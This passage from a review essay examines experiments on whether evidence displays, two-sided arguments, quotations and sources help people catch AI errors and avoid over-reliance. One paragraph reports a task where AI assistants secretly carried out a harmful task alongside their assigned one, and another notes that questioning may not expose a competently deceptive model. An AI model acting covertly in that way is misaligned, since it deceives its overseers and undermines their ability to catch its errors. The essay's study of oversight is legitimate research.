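The model's Brier score was 0.178, so someone who copied it every time would have beaten the average unaided person by only 0.022. Groups of 60 to 90 people are too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. Kornowicz acknowledges that the model was hardly better than the participants, but points out that researchers often use models of similar accuracy.

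The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy at which the display in the house-price experiment would stop helping. If people had behaved the same way in both experiments, he should have found no overall benefit. He also measured only overall accuracy, which can hide a trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance.

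But the experiments differed in other ways too. People judging houses had six features and three price bands, and their display opened with the weights for a low price. People judging incomes had 20 facts and two possible answers, and saw no evidence until they asked for it. Miller co-wrote the house-price paper, while Kornowicz had no part in developing the method.

### Where is the ship going?

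*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), which Miller also co-wrote, tested weight of evidence on a task of working out someone's intentions. In the study, 275 people saw a map of a ship that might be fishing illegally. They judged which of three ports it was heading for and whether to send the coast guard.

One group saw a single prediction from the AI system with an explanation. Another saw a probability for each possibility, also with an explanation. The evaluative group saw no prediction, only the movements that counted most for and against each possibility. Everyone judged six scenarios, and the system was right in half of them.

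Each of the six scenarios had two decisions, so the groups could be compared 12 times. The evaluative group had significantly better Brier scores than the single-prediction group four times and significantly worse ones five times. Against the group that saw probabilities, it was better three times and never significantly worse.

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that their method helps in complex situations, mainly because of the results on where the ship was going. The evaluative group did worse than the single-prediction group in the first three scenarios and better in the last three. The researchers had designed the first two scenarios to be simple and the third to be hard, but decided afterwards that people had found the third easy.

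The system's accuracy could also explain this pattern. A recommendation should help people when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and the system was right in exactly half of the scenarios. If those were the first three, the results would show the usual trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance and have little to do with complexity.

The reliance results fit this explanation. When judging the destination, the evaluative group over-relied on the system less often than either of the other groups, and under-relied on it more often. The results for the coast guard decision are less clear, because the paper describes the difference in over-reliance as not significant but gives a p-value of 0.02, which would normally count as significant.

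People in the evaluative group were also quicker than those who saw probabilities, who took 15% longer. The difference from the single-prediction group was small and not significant. The speed may not be an advantage, because Alshehri and colleagues suspect that people didn't examine every possibility and used the evidence to confirm what they already thought.

The method may also have picked the wrong evidence to show. Alshehri and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that could be driving to a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. After each of six movements, the total weight of evidence for the supermarket is 0, 0, 0.22, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.64. Their rule chooses the sixth movement as the best support because the total is highest then. But the sixth movement added only 0.13, while the fifth added 0.25, so someone checking the system's reasoning would learn more from the fifth.

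### When the model is confident and wrong

Le and colleagues also asked another 95 people to explain their choices about the same houses. Those shown weights for every band referred to the weights more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. For one house, the weights for "low" and "medium" were about equally strong, and several people realised that the model couldn't separate the two. One of them chose "medium" because the age of the house counted strongly against "low".

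For another house, every weight supported "medium", and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone chose "medium", but the house belonged in the high band. Weights can show that a model is unsure, which helps people catch its errors in close cases. Their serious limitation for oversight is that they don't help when the model is confident and wrong, because the evidence comes from the same model and shares its mistake.

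One response is to combine several explanation methods. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, in *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, built a conversational system that uses three. Each method labels every feature as a pro, a con or neutral for every possible answer. The system then calculates how much the three methods agree, and a language model answers the user's questions about the results.

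Most people in the study (72%) thought three explanations made the system more reliable. But all three methods explain the same model. If the model has learned a false pattern, the methods may well agree on it, and a high consensus score may only make people more confident in the error.

The study provides little evidence on accuracy. Fifty people read one online discussion post and ten questions about it with the system's answers, then chose the post's topic from four options. The correct topic, atheism, was chosen by 88%, and the rest chose Christianity. Ermellino and colleagues take this as a sign that the system helps people catch a classifier's mistakes. But nobody did the task without the system or with an ordinary recommendation, and one post is too few to estimate how often people would catch mistakes. The ratings were fairly positive, with 66% satisfied and 58% finding the explanations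 easy to understand.

It may be more useful to let people correct the features a model detects. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer that highlights the part of the image behind each feature it detects. If the system has mistaken a shadow for irregular colouring, the doctor can correct this, and the system updates its suggested diagnoses. She can also add other diagnoses and see the evidence for and against them. This lets her catch a confident error, but only because she can examine the lesion herself, so it would not work for an overseer who depends on the AI system for the facts.

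### Would it work better for doctors?

Miller's proposal is meant to make better use of people's expertise, but the experiments on houses, incomes and ships all recruited members of the public online. Experts might do better because they are more likely to notice when a weight makes no sense. But they might do worse if they already rely too little on AI, since hiding its answer could make that problem worse. Le and colleagues point to earlier research in which radiologists who had already made their own judgment were less inclined to use an AI system's advice, even though the system was more accurate.

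Some researchers have tried similar ideas in medicine. Alshehri and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues (2024) as a sign that this approach leads to more informed and responsible decisions. That is encouraging, but doctors can be better informed without catching more of a system's errors. Another variant, which resembles a court trial, gives a doctor competing diagnoses with a justification for each. The most useful test would compare the accuracy of doctors who see one diagnosis with that of doctors who see two, separately for cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong.

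*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that applies weight of evidence to images of skin lesions. It looks for features that a doctor would recognise, such as reddish structures or a whitish veil, and calculates how far each one supports a diagnosis. *Domain 2* contains the materials for a user study in which participants diagnose lesions both with a recommendation and with the evaluative version, then say which they prefer and discuss the evidence in an interview. This is a good way to find out how people use the two displays, but accuracy is harder to measure with only a few images.

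The skin cancer tool covers seven possible diagnoses, which is closer to real medical work than two or three options but gives users much more to read. Ermellino and colleagues warn that their system can become overwhelming as the number of options and features grows. The skin cancer tool avoids this by showing the evidence for one diagnosis at a time, and users needn't look at all seven, according to its tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*. That makes the task manageable, but it also lets a doctor open only the diagnosis she already favours.

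## Does reading arguments for both answers help people catch a language model's errors?

Unlike the software in the experiments on houses, incomes and ships, a language model can argue persuasively for the wrong answer. Even so, people who read arguments for both answers seem to catch more of the model's errors than people who read only a recommendation. No experiment has yet clearly shown that they answer more questions correctly overall.

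### A model that is right three times out of four

The most informative test is the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which used questions on law, medicine and Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, each with two possible answers. For every participant, the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

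Participants first gave a probability for each answer without help. Half of them then read an argument for each answer, with a warning that at least one argument must contain a mistake and both might. All participants could then question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before giving a final probability, but they couldn't look anything up online. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

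Recchia and colleagues write in the main text that GPT-4 produced the arguments, but in an appendix they write that GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 seems more likely, because they also explain in the appendix that they picked topics on which that model was right about 75% of the time. Both models date from 2023.

The researchers had preregistered eight hypotheses, meaning they published the hypotheses and their planned analyses before running the experiment. Planned tests deserve more trust because researchers who search their data afterwards can nearly always find some striking difference.

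| Result | Both arguments, then chat | Chat only | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% | Preregistered, no significant benefit |
| Shift towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.07 | 1.60 | Significant, but not one of the eight hypotheses |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | Higher | Lower | Exploratory, p < 0.001 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 | Preregistered as a secondary analysis, p = 0.006 |

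The model alone scored 75%. People who only chatted did significantly worse, while those who had also read the arguments came close to the model's score. But the planned comparison between the two groups found no significant benefit from the arguments. A rough 95% interval for their effect runs from 2 percentage points worse to 10 points better, so the result is consistent with either a useful improvement or none.

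The arguments clearly made people less willing to follow the model. A log-odds shift of 1.60 multiplies the odds by about 5, and a shift of 1.07 multiplies them by about 2.9. Someone who started at 50% would end at 83% for the model's answer after the larger shift and 74% after the smaller one.

An overseer should become more doubtful mainly when the model is wrong. Across both groups, people moved further towards the model's answer when it was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80). The researchers predicted that reading both arguments would widen this gap, but the experiment didn't support this (p = 0.48).

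The arguments improved accuracy on the model's errors, possibly because even indiscriminate doubt can have this effect. If people are already less sure of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones, a general drop in confidence will bring their confidence below 50% on more wrong answers than right ones. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy where the model was right.

The improvement on questions the model got wrong is the result that matters most for oversight, and it needs a planned replication. Each person saw only one such question, so the comparison is based on 192 answers, about 96 in each group.

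### Why the Brier score got worse

Accuracy depends only on which answer a person favours, while the Brier score also depends on how sure they are. Suppose two overseers each judge 100 of a model's answers, 75 of which are right. The first gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. She judges 75 correctly, catches no errors and has a Brier score of 0.19. The second catches 10 of the 25 errors and wrongly rejects 8 right answers, so she judges 77 correctly. But she is only 60% sure of each judgment, so her Brier score is 0.21, which is worse.

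The second overseer is better at spotting errors and slightly more accurate overall, but her score is worse because she understates how often she is right. If she had stated 77% confidence each time, her score would have been 0.18.

Something similar probably happened in the experiment, where people who only chatted deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. Recchia and colleagues note that the difference in Brier scores might not appear with a less accurate model.

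The scores are almost certainly sums of the squared errors for both answers, which doubles them. That would explain why they look much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Without the doubling, a group that was right 73% of the time could have reached 0.376 only by being completely certain whenever it was wrong and about 62% sure whenever it was right. Halving the scores gives 0.19 with the arguments and 0.16 without them. Assigning a 75% chance of being correct to every one of the model's answers would also have scored 0.19.

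### How people noticed the errors

People correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out why. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 12, the person had clicked the right option by accident, known the answer already, used an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. So people caught about one in five of the model's errors by questioning it well.

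Contradictions also helped people catch errors in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. When people rejected a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT, the most common reason (41%) was that its explanation contradicted its verdict. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. In its explanation, ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in a Bronx cemetery.

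People who saw both sides most often chose the more convincing one (42%). In 27% of cases they noticed that both sides supported the same answer. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000. ChatGPT wrote in both arguments that there was more than one sled, although one argument was supposed to support the claim. Sometimes ChatGPT ignored the instruction and argued for the other answer.

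These clues helped people because GPT-3.5 was bad at defending false answers. A stronger model can probably write a consistent case for almost anything, so a reader would have to know something about the subject or check a source. Recchia and colleagues similarly argue that questioning a model to find contradictions won't expose one that deceives competently or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

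A long conversation isn't necessarily a sign of good questioning either. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that their participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On reading comprehension questions, the number of messages was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The factual results fit the idea that people did best when they knew the answer or quickly deferred to the model. But people probably also talk for longer about harder questions, so the results don't show that extra questioning did any harm.

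The prospect of a bonus didn't seem to help. Half of the 192 people knew they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating how they questioned it, but they did no better than the others. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person's long conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

### Should the model's own answer stay visible?

In the fact-checking experiment, which used ChatGPT in July and August 2023, reading arguments for both answers raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

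This result may differ from the larger experiment's partly because Si and colleagues hid ChatGPT's verdict from people who saw both sides. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people could press a button to put the original question to the model, so they could read both arguments and still find out which answer it gave. Knowing that answer is useful when the model is right 75% of the time. The two experiments also differed in their questions, the time people spent and the chance to ask follow-up questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

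In an older study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI help came from RoBERTa, a language model that predates chatbots, which the researchers had trained to classify text. Everyone with AI help saw the model's answer and its confidence throughout. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, and others saw explanations of the model's top two answers.

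For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words, with a different colour for each answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option. Explaining two answers instead of one made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy over showing only the model's answer and confidence. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw one explanation.

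In a smaller pilot, a second explanation seemed to reduce over-reliance but helped less when the model was right. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried explaining the second answer only when the model was unsure. This makes sense because the break-even ratio is much lower in those cases. Of the 50 reviews in each set, the model got 18 right and 7 wrong in the less confident half, and 24 right and 1 wrong in the more confident half. In the less confident half, a display that makes people more doubtful raises overall accuracy if it gains more than about 2.6 points on the model's errors for each point it loses on the model's right answers. In the more confident half, it has to gain more than 24.

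The selective display made people less likely to agree with the model when it was unsure, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, even when one of the researchers picked the highlighted passages by hand. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had become suspicious of the model still had to work out the right answer themselves. With only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the harder part is knowing when the suspicion is justified.

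### When people write the arguments

If GPT-3.5's errors were easier to catch because its arguments were poor, arguments by skilled writers who want to persuade should help less. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested such arguments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argue for one of two answers to a question about each, using short quotations as support. The writers earned 10 cents whenever an argument for the right answer persuaded a judge, and 50 cents whenever one for the wrong answer did.

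The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the passage. They saw it by itself, with the quotations for each answer, or with both the quotations and the arguments. The results below are ranges because the researchers chose the wrong answers in three ways and reported the results for each separately.

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage only | 63–70% |
| Passage and quotations | 72–74% |
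| Passage, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |

The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm. Judges were a little more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, whether the answer was right or wrong. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them, but those workers were no less accurate than the rest.

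The time limit probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help. Judges had to read two arguments and still search the story, but most finished early, and in a pilot, allowing 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. Parrish and colleagues wondered whether the arguments failed because neither writer answered the other, but *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

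The experiment is only partial evidence about AI advice. It included no adviser with a track record and no recommendation to distrust, so it couldn't test whether a second argument stops people from deferring out of habit. It does suggest that reading a pair of arguments gives people little extra help in finding the truth when capable writers wrote both.

### Telling people what to check

An AI system could also encourage doubt by suggesting how to verify its answer. Recchia and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For a translation into Lojban, the list included the exact meanings of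 the two words that differed between the options.

The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them, and the preregistered tests found no significant difference. In the first wave of 67 people, those with lists did slightly worse. This disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each right answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

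After searching, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. But an explanation can contain many true statements and still reach a false conclusion. A case for the other answer might at least have given people a second set of statements to look up, but this experiment didn't include one.

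Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited these ten separately and didn't assign them at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it's possible that seeing GPT-4's answer first didn't reduce people's mistakes.

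### Newer models

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with a newer model. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, supplied the answers, and the related model DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments. Each participant judged eight answers as right or wrong, and four of the eight were right.

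All participants saw R1's answer. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw an argument for it, a third saw arguments for and against it, and a fourth saw R1's reasoning trace, the long working the model writes before it answers. (A fifth group saw a summary of the trace.) The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| What people saw | Right when R1 was right (a) | Right when R1 was wrong (b) | Right overall |
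|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |

Adding the argument against R1's answer raised people's accuracy by about 11 points when R1 was wrong and lowered it by about 7 when R1 was right. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off, although here people could see the model's answer all along. So keeping that answer visible doesn't necessarily prevent the loss of accuracy when the model is right.

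When the model is wrong half the time, people are right more often if they read both arguments than if they read only the argument in favour of the model's answer. If people behaved the same way with a better model, this advantage would disappear once the model was right about 61% of the time. At 75%, people would get 64% right with both arguments and 67% with only the argument in favour.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only weakly supports this, because people who saw the reasoning trace were equally accurate overall. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, which would be worse for catching errors but better when using a reliable model. Each group also had only 25 people, and a rough 95% interval for the 11-point gain on errors runs from 2 points worse to 25 points better.

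The two-sided explanation helped most when people doubted that they could solve the problem themselves, as overseers of advanced AI systems often will. Reasoning traces and their summaries seemed more useful for familiar problems.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a related format with doctors in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. GPT-4 gave some of them a single diagnosis, some a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and some a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with radiologists who had no help, accuracy was 5 points higher with the single diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12 points higher with the step-by-step reasoning. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically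 significant.

The list also seemed to increase over-reliance. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists in the other two groups followed a wrong diagnosis less than a third of the time. Perhaps a list of alternatives makes the top choice look like the result of a careful comparison.

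However, GPT-4 did worse in this format. Its first diagnosis was wrong for seven of the 20 patients, compared with five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step, so the groups saw different errors. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, radiologists with the list did about as well as those with the reasoning (96% and 94%). A ranked list also shows which answer the model prefers and gives no argument against it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of showing people two opposing cases of equal standing.

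None of these experiments used a model trained to write arguments for a judge, and such training could make a difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to argue against an opponent with models trained to persuade a judge without one. Each model then wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's, so the judges, which were also language models, saw the same format either way. The judges were more accurate when they read arguments from the models trained against an opponent. Nobody seems to have tested whether such arguments would also help a person whose adviser is usually right.

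## Does plain evidence work better than rival answers?

A language model can argue well for a wrong answer, but it can't change the wording of a genuine quotation. An AI system could therefore give a simpler kind of help by finding evidence without adding arguments. In one large comparison, people who saw only search results and quotations judged more accurately than people who saw a full case for each answer. But their advantage over people with no help was small, and it disappeared once people had more practice.

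### Ten groups checking doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts, then tested it on sentences that Google's chatbot had written in late 2023 and early 2024. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected short quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict.

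The researchers split online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. Everyone could search the web. One group got no help from the fact-checker, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, with warnings that it could be misleading. One of the nine, the both-sides group, saw two complete outputs, one concluding "accurate" and one "inaccurate", each with its own searches, quotations and reasoning. The main results cover the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower.

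| What people saw | Right when the AI was right (a) | Right when the AI was wrong (b) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |
| A full case for each answer | about 69% | about 59% | 65% |

(The approximate figures are estimates from the overall results and the reported regressions. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people with no help, but only 67.3% fits the other results.)

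Search results and quotations raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). They helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The full recommendation helped more when the verdict was right, but it lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the verdict was wrong. The two rival cases avoided this over-reliance, but they made no significant difference in either situation, so the result doesn't show that they improved judgment. Overall accuracy was 8 points lower with them than with the quotations (p = 0.003).

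The sum of a and b was also highest with quotations, at 1.43. It was 1.33 without help, 1.31 with the full recommendation and about 1.28 with two cases.

The improvement over working unaided is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group. Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this strong would be roughly one in five.

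The quotations' advantage over the full recommendation also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with people shown the full recommendation, people shown quotations did about 19 points better when the fact-checker was wrong and 7 points worse when it was right. People would therefore do better overall with the full recommendation if more than about 74% of the verdicts were right, but only 60.5% were right on these doubtful sentences. Where the fact-checker was more confident, people did better with some of the other displays than with the quotations.

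### Why quotations might help more than arguments

A wrong verdict can rest on good evidence. In one example, the fact-checker concludes that strawberries supply a significant part of the vitamin C people need each day, because 100 grams contain 58.8 milligrams and an adult needs 40. But another quotation it selected gives a general range of 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams of fresh strawberries, and 5 milligrams is only an eighth of what an adult needs. The verdict may still be right, but someone who reads the quotations can see a doubt that the explanation leaves out.

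Without the reasoning and the verdict, people may therefore avoid the steps where the fact-checker was most likely to go wrong, while keeping searches that were useful either way. Unsorted search results did little to improve accuracy, which was 68.7% with them. The improvement seems to have come from the selected quotations, although accuracy with them wasn't significantly higher than with unsorted results. A verdict significantly misled people when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not on its own.

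The experiment was an unusually hard test of the both-sides format. The fact-checker had reached each of the two verdicts in at least 38% of its runs on these sentences, so it could often make a plausible case for either. If it had consistently reached one verdict on a sentence, the case for the other might have been visibly worse, but nobody in the experiment saw two cases for such a sentence. The researchers also used the fact-checker's best run for each verdict rather than training it to argue for a given side.

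### What practice and pay changed

Jain and colleagues later ran more experiments with the same pool of workers, who by then had done more fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier group's accuracy with quotations. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full recommendation with a confidence score now lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The researchers didn't retest the both-sides format.

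Practice is the obvious explanation, but the two waves didn't include exactly the same people, and some weaker checkers may have dropped out after the first. Either way, the quotations helped the less skilled group but not the more skilled one.

Paying for accuracy had a similar effect. In separate groups, workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided workers offered the bonus did better on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong (67% compared with 61%). The advantage of quotations over no help shrank from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. But the bonus didn't stop people from over-relying on the full recommendation.

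People who have learned to search well, or have a reason to try harder, can find much of the evidence themselves. Quotations might still help when they can't, for example when an AI system has read thousands of documents they have no time to open. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants checked claims against the public web.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences because they wanted people to decide only those and the fact-checker to decide the rest. Accepting every verdict from the fact-checker gave 87.7% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Using the majority answer of several unaided people for the 280 doubtful sentences raised this to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences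 they measured the result on.

When people had quotations, their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and the whole system's accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people were unaided. However, the unaided answers came from the first wave of the study, while the group with quotations could include anyone who had taken part since. When practised workers later did the task both ways, the system reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them. Practice may therefore explain most of the earlier difference, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it could have played a part.

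This way of dividing the work also leaves the fact-checker's confident mistakes uncorrected. It got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people, so nobody would have looked at the other 125 or so.

The approach achieved even less on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions that included web research, reading comprehension, science and logic puzzles. The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers was right on 69.3%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

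In the deception-detection tasks, people and GPT-5-mini read records of AI assistants at work and judged whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some of the assistants had secretly carried out a harmful task alongside their assigned one. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so sending people its least confident judgments would have been no better than choosing at random.

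Xu and colleagues suggest looking at the type of case instead. In one set of conversations, the cases that only people got right involved social manipulation, such as coaxing a user to find a researcher's email address, while those that only the model got right involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. A rule based on this difference might work better, but someone would need to test it on new conversations.

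### Showing the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also gave 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, with a brief explanation of each. On the 122 such questions in the test set, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the model's figure came from a vote among 20 attempts. When the researchers also took a majority vote among the people, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

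Most of the improvement came from questions that the model got right. On those questions, individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = 0.006). On questions the model got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition Jain and colleagues use, because people did no worse on the model's errors than they would have without help. Still, when the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% of the cases where they rejected its suggestions.

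A list of two answers can lead people to defer to the model because it gives a reason to accept each answer and no reason to doubt either. The order may reveal which answer the model ranked higher. On some science and reasoning questions, people seemed to focus on the first suggestion when the second was correct.

Another problem is that many of the questions had more than two possible answers. Some had as many as eleven options, and others were open-ended. In a true-or-false task, one of the two answers must be right, but here both suggestions could be wrong, and then comparing them carefully wouldn't produce the right answer.

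After reading through individual questions, Xu and colleagues also concluded that suggestions help when they make an answer easier to verify. For instance, someone answering a question about a long story can look for the passage that would support a suggested answer. On tedious problems, such as working out a long chain of nested "and", "or" and "not" statements, people seemed to accept a suggestion to avoid doing the work. On 15 questions, most unaided people were right, but most people who saw two wrong suggestions answered incorrectly. On 18 others, most people answered correctly despite seeing two wrong suggestions.

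### Sources beside an answer

Commercial chatbots usually show sources alongside an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the separate effects of sources and explanations. They gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The system's answer came with an explanation, links to three real and relevant web pages, both, or neither.

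| What came with Theta's answer | Right when Theta was right (a) | Right when Theta was wrong (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Links improved people's accuracy whether Theta was right or wrong, while an explanation improved it only when Theta was right. People caught the most errors with links alone. But if they behaved the same way with a better system that was right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation to the links would raise their overall accuracy.

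Most people never opened a link (189 of the 308). When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more. People who opened a relevant page still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may not have found the passage they needed, or may have believed Theta over the page.

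Contradictions in the explanations helped people here, as they had in the experiments with ChatGPT. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People answered 30% of the questions correctly when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

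People are more likely to look at evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review eight fact-checks by an AI system that was right half the time. Each fact-check came with two documents that people could open on the same screen. Only three opened no documents at all, and 64% opened both for every claim.

A written explanation made people check the evidence less. Of those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. But this didn't clearly lead people to accept more wrong verdicts. They accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an ordinary explanation and 32% with one that explained why the system was uncertain.

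Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That may be true, but with about 70 people per group, their experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found. People also chose between using the verdict and doing more research, which made the task easier because they could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right answer.

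Everyone in that experiment saw the AI system's verdict, so we can't tell from it whether the documents would have worked better alone. A small pilot gives some indication of how people might use them. When Warren and colleagues asked only whether each claim was true, participants often read the documents and ignored the verdict and the explanation. The researchers then changed the task to make people consider the AI system's output.

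### When the reasoning is the evidence

People scored much higher with written explanations in one of the experiments that Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The researchers gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got 60% right. People scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer, 47.0% when they also saw a probability for every option, and 72.5% when they saw the answer with a written explanation.

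The explanation helped people accept right answers (89%, compared with 63% for the answer alone) and correct wrong ones (48%, compared with 28%). A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the question. An explanation of a fact-check is harder to test because it summarises sources that the reader may not have seen.

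The result needs replication because each group had only 20 people. It also didn't hold for visual puzzles, where adding an explanation or probabilities made no significant difference. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that removing the reasoning will always help.

### Who chooses the evidence?

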